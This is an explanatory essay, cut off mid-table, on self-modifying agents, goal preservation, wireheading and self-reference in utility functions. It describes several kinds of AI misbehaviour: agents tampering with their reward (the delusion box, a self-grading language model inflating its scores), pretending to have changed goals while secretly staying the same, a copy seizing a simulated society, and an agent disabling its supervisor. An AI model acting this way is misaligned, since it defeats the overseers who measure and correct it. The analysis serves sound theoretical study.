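An agent that chooses imperfectly has no such protection. Suppose it accepts any plan whose value is within ε of the best. Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ today. The agent may therefore accept a plan that will cost its successor up to

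δ = ε/γᵗ⁻¹

at step t, until the successor has nothing left to lose. With γ = 0.9, this limit grows about tenfold every 22 steps.

Tětek and colleagues give a construction that comes close to the limit. Suppose the robot arm's program gets a utility of 1 for each day it works and 0 for each day it doesn't. It installs a successor every day, and the line of successors works for 66 days and then stops forever. On the first day, the program values all the lost work at 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01, so it accepts the plan. On day 67, the successor does none of the remaining work, and that same loss is now worth 10.

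An agent that had to choose an action within 0.01 of the best every day couldn't stop on day 67. Self-modification lets the first version approve the later ones in advance, when their failures seem tiny. The comparison assumes that an agent that can't modify itself would pass this daily test, but a fixed program with a retirement date in its code would fail it just as badly.

The problem arises sooner with heavier discounting. With the same initial error of 0.01, the limit reaches the maximum after about 8 steps if γ is 0.5, but only after more than 900 if γ is 0.99. The loss may not matter if the designers care that much less about the future, but it does if they chose the discount factor only to make the agent's calculations manageable.

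A successor can also fail early in rare cases. For example, the agent might accept a successor that becomes useless after an observation that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, because the expected loss is below 0.01.

These results describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way. Knowing about its own errors wouldn't necessarily make an agent more cautious because, as they point out, any reasoning it did about those errors would be subject to the same errors.

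### When other agents can read the utility function

Hibbard assumed that the environment can't read the agent's program. Everitt and colleagues similarly assumed that the agent's self-modifications don't affect what it observes. Either assumption could fail if there are other agents, because they might treat the agent differently once they knew what it wanted.

Omohundro had allowed for this. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, list three exceptions that he made to goal preservation. An agent might have preferences about the form of its own utility function, storing the function might be expensive, or a change might improve how others treat the agent. Miller and his co-authors developed the last exception. They argue that an agent would usually need to meet three conditions before it changed its function:

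- It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Promises are the simplest case. Suppose Alice offers the red-ball program 12 red balls today if it promises to give her 3 tomorrow. Once the program has 16 balls, line 1 will favour keeping them all. Alice can read line 1, so she keeps her 12 balls, and the program is left with 4.

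The program can solve this by adding a term to line 1 that subtracts 10 for each broken promise. Keeping all 16 balls would then score 6, while handing over 3 would score 13. Alice sees the new line and delivers the crate. The program ends up with 13 red balls instead of 4, which is better by the original line 1. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a similar example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts.

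This example relies on the program deciding again after it has the crate. An updateless agent could keep its promise without changing its utility function, but Alice would then need to read its decision rule as well as line 1. Miller et al. mention that the choice of decision theory probably matters to their cases, but they don't pursue the point.

They describe several other reasons to change:

- *Threats*: An agent can add a term that makes it want revenge even when revenge is costly, which may deter an attack.
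- *Bargaining*: Two agents have to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent has made the same change.
- *Blackmail*: An agent that would hate to give in is a poor target.
- *Enemies*: An agent that wants paperclips can make itself hate green ones. Its enemies may then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

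*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) adds a cruder case, in which a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser would still decide based on which choice leads to more paperclips, and that choice might be to obey.

An agent can sometimes earn trust through a reputation for honesty instead of changing its utility function. But that reputation is less convincing if the agent can rewrite itself, because it could cheat today and then win back everyone's trust by editing its utility function. Refusing to make such an edit also looks suspicious when the agent is able to make it.

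An agent wouldn't necessarily want to make itself completely honest, though. Miller and his co-authors imagine an agent that will have to defend a castle, which is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If the attacker can't tell which it is, it will only raid the fields. Suppose the agent loses 20 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. An agent that can lie can't convince the attacker of anything, so it always loses 20. An agent that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that's true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. This agent loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average.

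The red-ball program would do best by convincing Alice that it had changed while secretly staying the same. Alice knows this, so she will look for evidence that is hard to fake, and the program may have to make its code easier to read. It could also hide a routine that later restores the old line 1, but its successor wouldn't want that and would have a reason to search for the routine. These precautions make changing its utility function less attractive.

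A series of changes can also end badly. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives equal weight to both goals. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its utility function. They agree because, by their shared function, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, even though each change was an improvement according to the utility function it had at the time.

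To prevent this, the original agent could make its new function heavily penalise any further change that would be worse by the old one. But the thumbtack maximiser might then trust the agent less, because the old goal would still partly control what happened next.

Miller and his co-authors expect the strongest effect where many equally advanced agents compete for scarce resources, can't agree to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind. Suppose each agent gives a fraction p of its utility function to goals that make it an attractive partner, and gets more resources the higher p is. Competition then pushes p towards 1, and the survivors end up with nearly the same utility function, largely because agents that keep their original goals die out. This resembles the economic model in which perfect competition drives profits to zero.

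None of these cases refutes the goal preservation argument. The agent still judges each change by its present utility function, as step 1 requires. Step 3 fails because other agents react to the change in ways that make the outcomes better by that function. An agent far more powerful than all the others would not have this reason to change its utility function.

An agent can change what it pursues without changing its utility function. Miller and his co-authors describe an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it learns the answer, it can start pursuing the right one without editing its utility function, though it might delete the unused half to save memory.

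### Would it be irrational to drop a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge the inference from having a goal to having a reason to keep it. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The goal preservation argument is supposed to apply to agents with any goal, so it can appeal only to means-rationality. They argue that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal.

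In one example from Southan and his co-authors, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and doesn't paint on the second day. They conclude that Marian never failed to take a required means to a goal she had, because she worked towards the goal while she had it and had no reason to paint after she lost it.

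One common view of rationality gives this some support. Suppose someone intends to catch a train and believes she must leave now to catch it. On this view, she is irrational if she keeps that intention and belief without also intending to leave. She can fix this by deciding to leave or by giving up the trip, and rationality doesn't require one over the other.

In the LessWrong discussion of *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claims only that it wouldn't be instrumentally irrational for AI systems to drop their goals, and he doesn't predict that they will.

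The most direct reply is that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she presses. Southan and his co-authors anticipated this reply, and they accept that it would normally be irrational for her to give up the means to her goal, for example by throwing away the paint. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the wall is left unfinished, she no longer has the goal of making it blue.

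A critic quoted in the discussion answers that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to a goal while it has that goal, not if it merely fails to achieve it, and that keeping the goal is one of those means. This seems right for any agent whose goal is about the world. The red-ball program would end up with 4 red balls if it switched to counting blue balls, and also if it blocked the hatch so that no more red balls could come in. Line 1 gives both outcomes the same score, so a program that has reason to avoid one has the same reason to avoid the other.

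Several commenters suspected that the objection describes agents that don't score the future with their present utility function. One of them wrote formulas for two kinds of agent. The realistic agent maximises the expected value of Σ V₀(sₜ), where V₀ is its present utility function and sₜ is the state of the world at time t, so it preserves its goal. The hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of Σ Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is whatever function it has at time t, so it would immediately give itself a goal that is easy to satisfy.

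Southan replied that he had neither agent in mind. His point is that dropping a goal doesn't frustrate anything, even if it doesn't satisfy anything. In another example from the paper, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. A commenter counted this as one failure, judged by the goal she had on Monday, but Southan counted none because she no longer had that goal on Tuesday.

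An agent could be built to count failures in Southan's way, with a utility function that subtracts a point each time the agent has a goal and fails to act on it. Such an agent could drop a goal without losing any points. But that function is partly about the agent's own goals, whereas line 1 is only about balls. Southan's reading is therefore possible for some agents, but it doesn't follow from simply having a goal.

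Another commenter, Seth Herd, thought the disagreement was about what a goal is. He doubted that something should count as a goal if it has none of the effects of a desire, so that it doesn't lead the agent to choose actions that would achieve it. Southan wanted a broader definition, because nobody knows what a superintelligent system would be like. He also found it plausible that people will build AI systems whose preferences preserve themselves, since humans are roughly like that, but he objected to deriving this self-preservation from instrumental rationality alone.

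On this point, his view is closer to that of Everitt and colleagues than it first appears, because their theorem also doesn't derive goal preservation from rationality alone. It assumes that the agent judges the future by its present utility function. The timing objection doesn't apply to agents that follow this rule and foresee the effects of changing themselves. But the objection does show that the rule is an assumption about how an agent works, which someone has to establish for each kind of agent.

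A weaker version of the argument is that agents will only tend to keep their goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested this with agents whose desires are picked at random, and found that instrumental rationality biases them towards choices that preserve those desires. The strength of this tendency may depend on what else an agent wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, in discussing self-preservation, that an action can help with one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. The same applies to preserving a goal. For example, someone with many ambitions might give one up to make room for the rest. But if a single utility function already weighs all of an agent's goals against each other, the agent can spend less time on one of them without deleting it.

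## Utility functions that refer to the agent itself

The red-ball program keeps line 1 because line 1 counts balls, and a successor that counted something else would collect fewer red ones. But a utility function can also refer to parts of the agent, such as its camera feed, its memory or the utility function itself. An agent that can change those parts may be able to raise its score without moving any balls.

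### Balls, readings and pointers

Suppose the room holds 4 red balls and a camera reports their number to the program. The program can rewrite the camera's output to show any number up to 999. Line 1 could take several forms:

- *The outside world*: the number of red balls in the room.
- *The agent's own readings*: the number of red balls the camera will report.
- *A pointer*: the score from whatever rule is in a certain memory register, or from whatever the designers would want on reflection.

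If line 1 counts balls in the room, rewriting the camera's output doesn't raise utility, because the room still holds 4 red balls. If line 1 counts what the camera will report, the same edit scores 999. Obtaining a high utility reading by tampering with how utility is measured or defined is called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the name to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

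The pointer to the register could refer to the rule stored there now or to the rule that will be there when the plan is finished. A program that scores plans with the current rule is "realistic", in the terms of the goal preservation theorems, and leaves the register alone. One that uses the future rule is "hedonistic" and should write in a rule that gives every room 999.

A pointer to the designers' wishes has the same weakness, since the program can also change what people want. Suppose line 1 scores a room by how much Alice will like it, and a certain drug makes people want nothing else. Giving Alice the drug may be the easiest way to get a high score. Adding "on reflection" helps only if line 1 also defines reflection and specifies that it starts from Alice as she is today.

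A utility function can be about the outside world even if the agent observes that world only through its sensors. Some people think every utility function must be about the agent's own readings, and *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a LessWrong post, describes their argument. They argue that the outside world affects your decisions only through your mind, so when you choose, you can compare only the experiences you expect to have. The red-ball program does get information about the room only through its camera, but its model of the world represents both the room and the camera. For the plan of rewriting the camera's output, the model predicts 4 red balls and a reading of 999, and line 1 can use either number.

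### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would choose to deceive themselves. Their agents resemble AIXI, except that everything they observe passes through a device called a delusion box. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and also a program for the box, which can replace the true observation with any other. At first the box lets everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents:

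| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | a reward signal from 0 to 1 that arrives with each observation | yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | yes, to display those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | each correct prediction of its next observation | yes, to make its observations predictable |
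| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many possible environments as it can | not consistently |

The agents don't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent gives it a probability of p, and expects an average reward of r per step if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes the agent gets the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly at lower values of p. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

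The goal-seeking agent may fake success at a much lower value of p, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the box can display success after one step, while real success takes four, faking success is worthwhile once p exceeds 2¹⁻⁴, or one-eighth.

The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it wants to learn about the world behind the box. The agent wrote the box's program, so it learns nothing new about that world from the output.

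The reinforcement-learning agent needs to replace only its reward, so it can still observe everything else, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up their view of the environment. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact, because the box gives it full reward for as long as that code is running.

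Ring and Orseau mostly argue for these results without proving them rigorously. Their comparison also leaves out the original red-ball program. All four agents get their utility from their history of observations, and none has a utility function about the objects behind the box. Hibbard proposed such functions the following year, in the same paper as his goal preservation proof. His agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations, then applies its utility function to the model.

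Curiosity doesn't fully protect an agent either. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a curious agent a "noisy TV" and an action that changed the channel. The agent earned reward for its prediction errors, so the TV rewarded it without helping with its task, though agents sometimes still learned the task. Ring and Orseau's result doesn't cover this case well, because their agent considers only environments that follow a deterministic program. It would treat each burst of noise as further evidence about which program it is in.

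Africa and Ting tested a simple form of wireheading on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model did a task and then graded its own answer. In one condition, this grade was the model's reward during training. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality. When Llama was rewarded by its own grades for summarising news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was only about 0.05. A version trained on outside scores alone reached an accuracy of about 0.20.

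The self-grading condition accounts for only part of the overrating. On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. A model could produce these results without foreseeing its reward and planning to raise it, because the training method strengthens whatever outputs come before a high reward, and a high grade always came before one. Mistral learned to do single-digit arithmetic with about 75% accuracy while still inflating its grades, so wireheading needn't replace the task completely.

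### Stable pointers to value

Demski describes two ways to connect an agent to a box that calculates utility. In the first, the agent predicts what number the box will produce under each plan and chooses the plan with the highest prediction, which gives it an incentive to tamper with the box. In the second, the agent predicts the outcome of each plan and uses the current box to score that outcome. It then has no incentive to tamper, because the current box assigns no extra utility to tampering. Daniel Dewey proposed the second design in 2011 and called it an observation-utility agent.

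This design removes what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. Designers could instead punish each kind of tampering, but they would have to anticipate every kind, and the agent might keep getting smarter while the list of punishments stayed the same.

The hard problem arises when nobody can write out the right utility function, so the agent's utility function has to refer to something else, such as what people want. Demski uses the term "stable pointer" for a reference that gives the agent no incentive to tamper with what it refers to.

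His follow-up post, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, shows how a pointer can fail even if the agent has an excellent model of the world. Suppose people train a system to build bridges by labelling examples as "bridge-building" or "not bridge-building". The system learns a physical model of what happened in each example and a rule that picks out the physical situations labelled "bridge-building". If someone holds a video of a bridge in front of its camera, the system can tell that no bridge is there.

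But the system might instead learn the rule "a situation that people labelled as bridge-building in my training data". This rule fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and better wherever the labellers made a mistake. More examples can't correct it, because it will match whatever labels people give them. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which bridges exist but nobody is labelling anything. For this to work, the system would have to explain its own concepts in terms people understand, which is itself a difficult problem.

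### A copy inside the ideal society

The easy problem can also turn into the hard one when an agent has logical uncertainty about its own utility function. Demski's example is an AI that tries to do what an imaginary human society would decide is best when deliberating under ideal conditions.

Suppose line 1 gives each room the score that this society would give it, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The real room holds 4 red balls and 6 blue ones. The program can't simulate a society, but it estimates a 0.8 chance that the society would count only red balls and a 0.2 chance that it would count them all. The room's expected score is therefore 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2.

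The program next works out that the society would realise it was part of a thought experiment. To understand what it was deciding about, it would simulate the real world, including an exact copy of the program. Suppose too that this copy could break out of the simulation and control the society's decisions. The program can then reason as follows:

1. My copy runs the same code on the same inputs, so it will choose whatever I choose.
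2. If I choose the policy "when inside a simulation, take over and make the society give every room 1,000", my copy will take over.
3. The society will then give every room 1,000.
4. Line 1 refers to that decision, so the real room is worth 1,000 as it stands.

The program hasn't edited line 1, and it has evaluated every policy by its present utility function. That was enough to solve the easy problem, but here the program doesn't know what its utility function works out to, and that depends on which policy it chooses.

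Demski tentatively proposes that the agent ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its utility function, and act as if it could affect only the real world. The program would hold the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 fixed while it compared policies, so taking over the society would score 5.2, the same as leaving it alone. The program could still revise those probabilities when it learned more about what people value.

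This resembles causal decision theory, which counts what an action causes and ignores anything merely correlated with it. An agent that followed that rule everywhere would be unable to cooperate with copies of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To avoid this, an agent would have to treat questions about its utility function differently from other questions, and it isn't clear how it would always tell them apart. Demski himself suspects that this account is too simple.

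### Goals with no value and goals with several

The ideal society's decision is a definite fact once the agent has settled on a policy, but some self-referring goals depend on something that isn't definite even then. Sentences that refer to themselves can have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the most famous example, the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true."

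Most self-reference is harmless. For example, a utility function can assign 1 to any future in which the agent still has that function, and 0 to the rest. A second function can assign 1 to any future in which the agent has deleted this second function. Both are well defined, because a program can use a quine to refer to its own text. An agent with the second function would delete it, since doing so achieves the maximum utility.

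Trouble starts when the utility of an outcome depends on the utility of that same outcome. Take this version of line 1:

```
utility(outcome) = 0 if utility(outcome) > 5, otherwise 10
```

If the utility is 10, it is more than 5, so it should be 0. If it is 0, it is not more than 5, so it should be 10. No number works. Swapping the two results gives a function with the opposite problem:

```
utility(outcome) = 10 if utility(outcome) > 5, otherwise 0
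```

Now both 10 and 0 are consistent, and nothing else in the program favours either. If run as ordinary code, each version would call itself forever. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to itself, but not that it will produce an answer.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, considers a theory on which a person's welfare is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus the total strength of her frustrated ones. Suppose her ordinary desires contribute −6 to her welfare, and she also has a desire of strength 10 for her welfare to be negative. If that desire is satisfied, her welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, which isn't negative, so the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, her welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, which is negative, so the desire is satisfied. If her only desire were instead to be well off, the theory wouldn't determine whether she is, because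 either answer is consistent.

One response is to deny that anyone can have the paradoxical desire. If a desire is a disposition to bring about certain outcomes, it must favour a consistent set of them. A person may still say that she wants to be badly off, but on this view she must want something else. Skow finds this strained, partly because two people's desires can together produce the paradox. If A's only desire is for B to be well off, and B's only desire is for A to be badly off, there is again no consistent answer to whether either is well off, though each desire looks ordinary.

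Skow prefers to let desires be satisfied by degrees, from −1 to 1. Suppose welfare W can range from −20 to 20, and the desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −W/20. Then

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/20),

so W = −4. The desire is satisfied to degree 0.2, which adds 2 to the original −6. Some solution exists whenever the degree varies continuously with welfare, for much the same reason that a continuous forecast of one's own behaviour has a fixed point. Skow accepts that a desire with a sharp cut-off at zero would still be impossible.

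Caring about others can cause the same trouble. Suppose two robots have 4 and 2 red balls, and each adds half of the other's utility to its own count. Their utilities are then about 6.67 and 5.33. If each adds *all* of the other's utility, the first robot's utility has to equal itself plus 6, which is impossible. If each still adds all of the other's utility but neither has any balls, their utilities can be any number, as long as they are equal.

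An agent that found such a definition in line 1 could smooth out the jump, as Skow does. Replacing the first rule above with "10 minus this utility" gives every outcome a utility of 5, which is consistent but leaves the agent with no preferences. The agent could also refuse circular definitions. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, proposes a similar restriction for paradoxes about choices that refer to themselves, based on the restrictions that Bertrand Russell and others introduced for logical paradoxes. The corresponding rule for utility functions would allow a score to depend only on things that can be worked out without it.

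When several values are consistent, the agent could adopt a rule such as "always take the lowest". It shouldn't choose a value separately for each outcome, because it could then justify doing whatever it liked, for example by giving 10 to leaving the crate alone and 0 to everything else.

### Does self-reference limit the goals of capable agents?

The orthogonality thesis, formulated by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A very capable agent might therefore care only about red balls. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* because he thinks the thesis, taken literally, is false for some goals about the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient might start out highly intelligent, but it wouldn't stay that way, and it is hard to see how it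 would have become intelligent in the first place. Another agent might want to prove the Gödel sentence of a more intelligent version of itself, but becoming more intelligent would change which sentence it had to prove.

Armstrong therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any goal that isn't hopelessly complex and doesn't intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence. This includes logically impossible goals. An agent could try to disprove a basic law of logic, much as mathematicians have sometimes looked for contradictions in their axioms. Such a goal gives every possible outcome the same low score, whereas the paradoxical line 1 gives no score at all.

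In 2023 the LessWrong writer lsusr argued in *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* that Armstrong's exception is much broader than it sounds. The argument concerns AI that tries to optimise the physical world, as opposed to a game such as chess:

1. A powerful AI of this kind is an important part of the world, so its world model has to include the AI itself.
2. The AI has a world model, a value function, and a search function that uses both to choose actions.
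3. The world model and the search function are both optimisers with different aims. The model's updates reduce its prediction errors, while the search tries to make the world score highly.
4. Each can interfere with the other. The model could mislead the search into making the world fit its mistaken predictions, and the search could tamper with what the model observes.
5. So unless the value function includes "don't break the world model", a sufficiently powerful AI will wirehead itself instead of optimising the world.

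In the comments, lsusr explained that the limit is on which values remain workable once an agent is intelligent enough, not on how intelligent it can be.

One commenter objected that an agent doesn't need a separate goal of protecting its world model, because an agent that wants something difficult will already want an accurate model of that thing and whatever affects it. The red-ball program supports this. Covering its camera with a photograph of 999 red balls would make it much worse at finding real ones, so that plan scores poorly under line 1, even though line 1 doesn't refer to cameras or models.

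Another commenter made a similar point about paperclips. If the value function uses the paperclip count reported by the agent's counting machinery, a weak AI may make paperclips while a strong one makes the machinery report a false count. The strong AI is still pursuing the goal its designers wrote, which referred to the reported count rather than to the paperclips themselves. Such an agent is not a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, because it combines high intelligence with a goal its designers didn't intend.

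Other critics questioned step 3, which treats the model and the search almost as separate agents. They argued that to mislead the search on purpose, the world model would have to be a complete AI inside the AI, with an accurate picture of the world, an understanding of how the search would react, and some way of choosing between lies. lsusr replied that the argument doesn't need rival agents, since any AI of this kind must aim at both a correct model and an optimised world. But the first objection applies to this reply too, because an agent can want a correct model as a means to the world it is trying to bring about.

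The argument also doesn't establish that the agent's goal must refer to the agent. Step 1 shows this only for a capable agent's world model, and Armstrong's exception is about goals. Line 1 can be only about balls even when the model includes the program, its camera and its register.

lsusr is right that the exception should extend to goals about parts of an agent's intelligence. Suppose a program's final goal is to believe that the room holds 999 red balls. It could start out with an excellent world model and use it to find the best way of corrupting that same model. Like Armstrong's agent that wants to be less efficient, it would be capable only until it succeeded.

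## Does a part that cannot be changed also escape understanding?

The red-ball program can edit line 1, even when it has no reason to. Its designers could prevent this by storing line 1 on a chip that the program can read but not write. Or they could run a separate supervisor program that compares line 1 with a saved copy every hour and reverses any change. Either method makes line 1 a protected part, meaning a part of a system that the process around it prevents from changing or restores after a change. Human hunger is similar, because a person who decides to skip lunch can't also decide to stop getting hungry.

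An agent may still be able to understand a part of itself that it cannot change, and the theorems about self-reference do not imply otherwise.

### The argument from protected parts

The numbered version here is a reconstruction that spells out each step:

1. An agent belongs to a larger process that resists changes to one of its parts, and that part shapes the agent's goals.
2. To understand itself fully, the agent needs a correct model of this part and of how it affects the agent's own thinking.
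3. Such a model would have to predict the agent's reasoning or certify that the reasoning is correct.
4. Theorems about self-reference show that no agent can do this for its own reasoning.
5. So the agent can't fully understand itself.

Premise 1 is true of many systems, but it is about writing, while understanding depends on reading, and hardware can allow either without the other. If the program could overwrite a register but not read it, it could replace its utility function without ever reading the old one. With the read-only chip, the program can read all of line 1 and include it in a description of itself, as a quine does. Protection even makes that description more reliable, because a copy of line 1 can't go out of date if the original never changes.

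Some protected parts are also hidden. Suppose the program can send the chip a description of a room and get back a score, but can't read the scoring rule. It can test the rule by describing imaginary rooms. If 4 red balls score 4, 16 score 16 and blue balls add nothing, the rule is probably a count of red balls, though it might be different for rooms with over a thousand balls. An engineer testing the chip from outside would have the same doubt, so self-reference doesn't cause it.

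Whether premise 2 is reasonable depends on what "fully" means. In a passage from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), quoted in the Rutgers course handout *Lecture 6 Quotes*, Douglas Hofstadter compares understanding brains in general to understanding car engines, and sees nothing in Gödel's theorem to prevent it. He contrasts this with understanding a single brain, let alone one's own, in every last detail. If "fully" means in every last detail, full self-understanding can be ruled out without a theorem of logic, because an exact running record of a machine's state would by itself fill the machine's memory.

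Premise 3 sets too high a standard. To see how line 1 affects its choices, the program can work out what it would do with a different line 1. It orders red balls now, and it would order blue ones if line 1 counted those. It can know this without proving that its axioms are sound or predicting every move it will make.

Premise 4 overstates the theorems. They rule out certain general abilities, such as correctly predicting every program that can react to the forecasts or, for a consistent system like PA, proving its own soundness. A particular agent may still be easy to predict. And for many systems that can't prove their own consistency, some other conclusive argument can establish it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

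Even if premises 2 to 4 were true, the conclusion would not depend on the protected part. Suppose two copies of the red-ball program differ only in where line 1 is stored, with one keeping it on a read-only chip and the other in ordinary memory. A programmer can make either copy act against its own forecasts, and Löb's theorem limits what each can prove. If the argument worked, it would also apply to agents that can change every part of themselves.

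### Learning about a part without changing it

A part that an agent can't change is harder to understand in practice, because the agent can't experiment by changing it and seeing what happens, which is a good way to find out what a part does.

Suppose the program's utility function and its estimates of risk are both somewhere in a huge table of numbers, which it can read but can't interpret. It notices that it always leaves the crate on the shelf alone. Leaving the crate means keeping 4 red balls, while pulling at it leads to 16 if it comes down safely and 1 if it slips. At least two explanations fit:

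- The program counts red balls but gives a safe landing a probability of only 0.15. Pulling is then worth 0.15 × 16 + 0.85 × 1 = 3.25, which is less than 4.
- The program gives a safe landing a probability of 0.3 but scores a room by the square root of the number of red balls. Pulling is then worth 1.9, against 2 for leaving the crate.

If the program could swap in a plain count for a few minutes, its behavior would show which explanation is right. It would keep leaving the crate alone if the first were right, but start pulling if the second were, because pulling would now be worth 5.5.

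An hourly supervisor leaves time for this experiment because a change can last up to an hour. But during that hour the agent would have a different goal and might disable the supervisor. An agent that wants to keep its current goal therefore has its own reason not to run the experiment.

A safer method is for the program to run a copy of itself in a simulated room, with the copy's utility function replaced, and watch what the copy does about the crate. This requires a place to run the copy that the supervisor doesn't control, and a simulation good enough that the copy behaves as the original would. The experiment also won't show how the supervisor affects the program, because the copy runs without one.

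The program can also learn about the protected part without changing it, by varying its own circumstances. Suppose it can trade its 4 red balls for a coin flip that returns 8 balls for heads or 1 for tails. A program whose utility is the number of balls will take the bet, which is worth 4.5 to it, while one whose utility is the square root of that number will refuse, because the bet is worth about 1.91 and keeping the 4 balls is worth 2. If the program knows that the coin is fair, its choice shows which kind of program it is. Decision theorists learn about people's utility functions in much the same way, from the choices people make.

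### A part that affects its own examination

A protected part can also distort the reasoning an agent would use to examine it. Suppose the program has a protected belief that crates slip one time in ten, and gives every other rate a probability of 0, but they actually slip seven times in ten. The camera shows frequent slips, but under the usual rule for updating probabilities, a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. The program will attribute the slips to bad luck or a faulty camera. If an engineer tells it that the belief is wrong, it will conclude that the engineer is mistaken.

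Enough evidence would overcome a less extreme bias. Suppose the program starts with odds of a million to one against the higher rate. Each slip multiplies the odds in favour of that rate by 0.7/0.1 = 7, so eight slips in a row would bring them to nearly 6 to 1.

The utility function can affect self-examination more simply, by determining which questions are worth investigating. Line 1 assigns no value to self-knowledge, so the program will study its own workings only if it predicts that it will end up with more red balls by doing so.

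An agent may therefore stay ignorant of a protected part for ordinary reasons. It may be unable to read the part or test its effects, or the part may control how the agent weighs the evidence. These obstacles depend on how the agent is built, and an outsider with better access could often find what the agent misses.

### Does every change need something that stays the same?

The converse question is whether a system could have no protected parts at all. In another passage on the Rutgers handout, Hofstadter observes that people change their mental rules, and the rules for changing those rules, while their neurons keep working the same way. He makes a similar point about LISP programs that rewrite themselves. The interpreter that runs them stays the same, and only the data it processes changes.

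A robot could go further by replacing the processor that runs its interpreter. The laws of physics would still not change, but they aren't a part of the robot.

Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that self-modification always depends on some structure that the modification leaves unchanged. Without it, nothing would make the result a changed version of the same system rather than a new one. Perrier calls this structure a supplement, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. He cites von Neumann's automaton as a precedent because the automaton copies its description without rewriting it.

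Perrier's formal model represents a system with three operators, which are rules that turn one state into another:

- The *update operator*, U, changes the system.
- The *difference operator*, D, gives each distinguishable part a different label, by multiplying it by a different number.
- The *self-representation operator*, R, builds the system's description of itself out of those differences.

Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. The expression [U, D] = UD − DU measures how far U and D are from commuting, and is 0 when they do. A supplement, in the formal sense, is anything that commutes with U. Perrier's main theorem is that

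[U, R] = Σ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ,

where the A's and B's depend on how R is built from D. If U and D don't commute, U and R usually won't either, except when the terms of the sum cancel out.

Self-modification is *weak* in this model if some non-trivial property commutes with all three operators and can therefore serve as the system's identity throughout. It is *strong* if U commutes with none of the operators that pick out the labelled parts. Perrier argues that strong self-modification "in general" leaves no property to secure the system's identity unconditionally, and that this would be true of a superintelligence able to change every part of itself. Existing self-rewriting programs do not meet this standard, because part of what they use to evaluate or represent themselves stays fixed.

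The definitions don't quite capture this idea, as a small example shows. Let the red-ball program have four possible states:

| Label | Arm | Line 1 counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | red balls |
| 2 | down | red balls |
| 3 | up | blue balls |
| 4 | down | blue balls |

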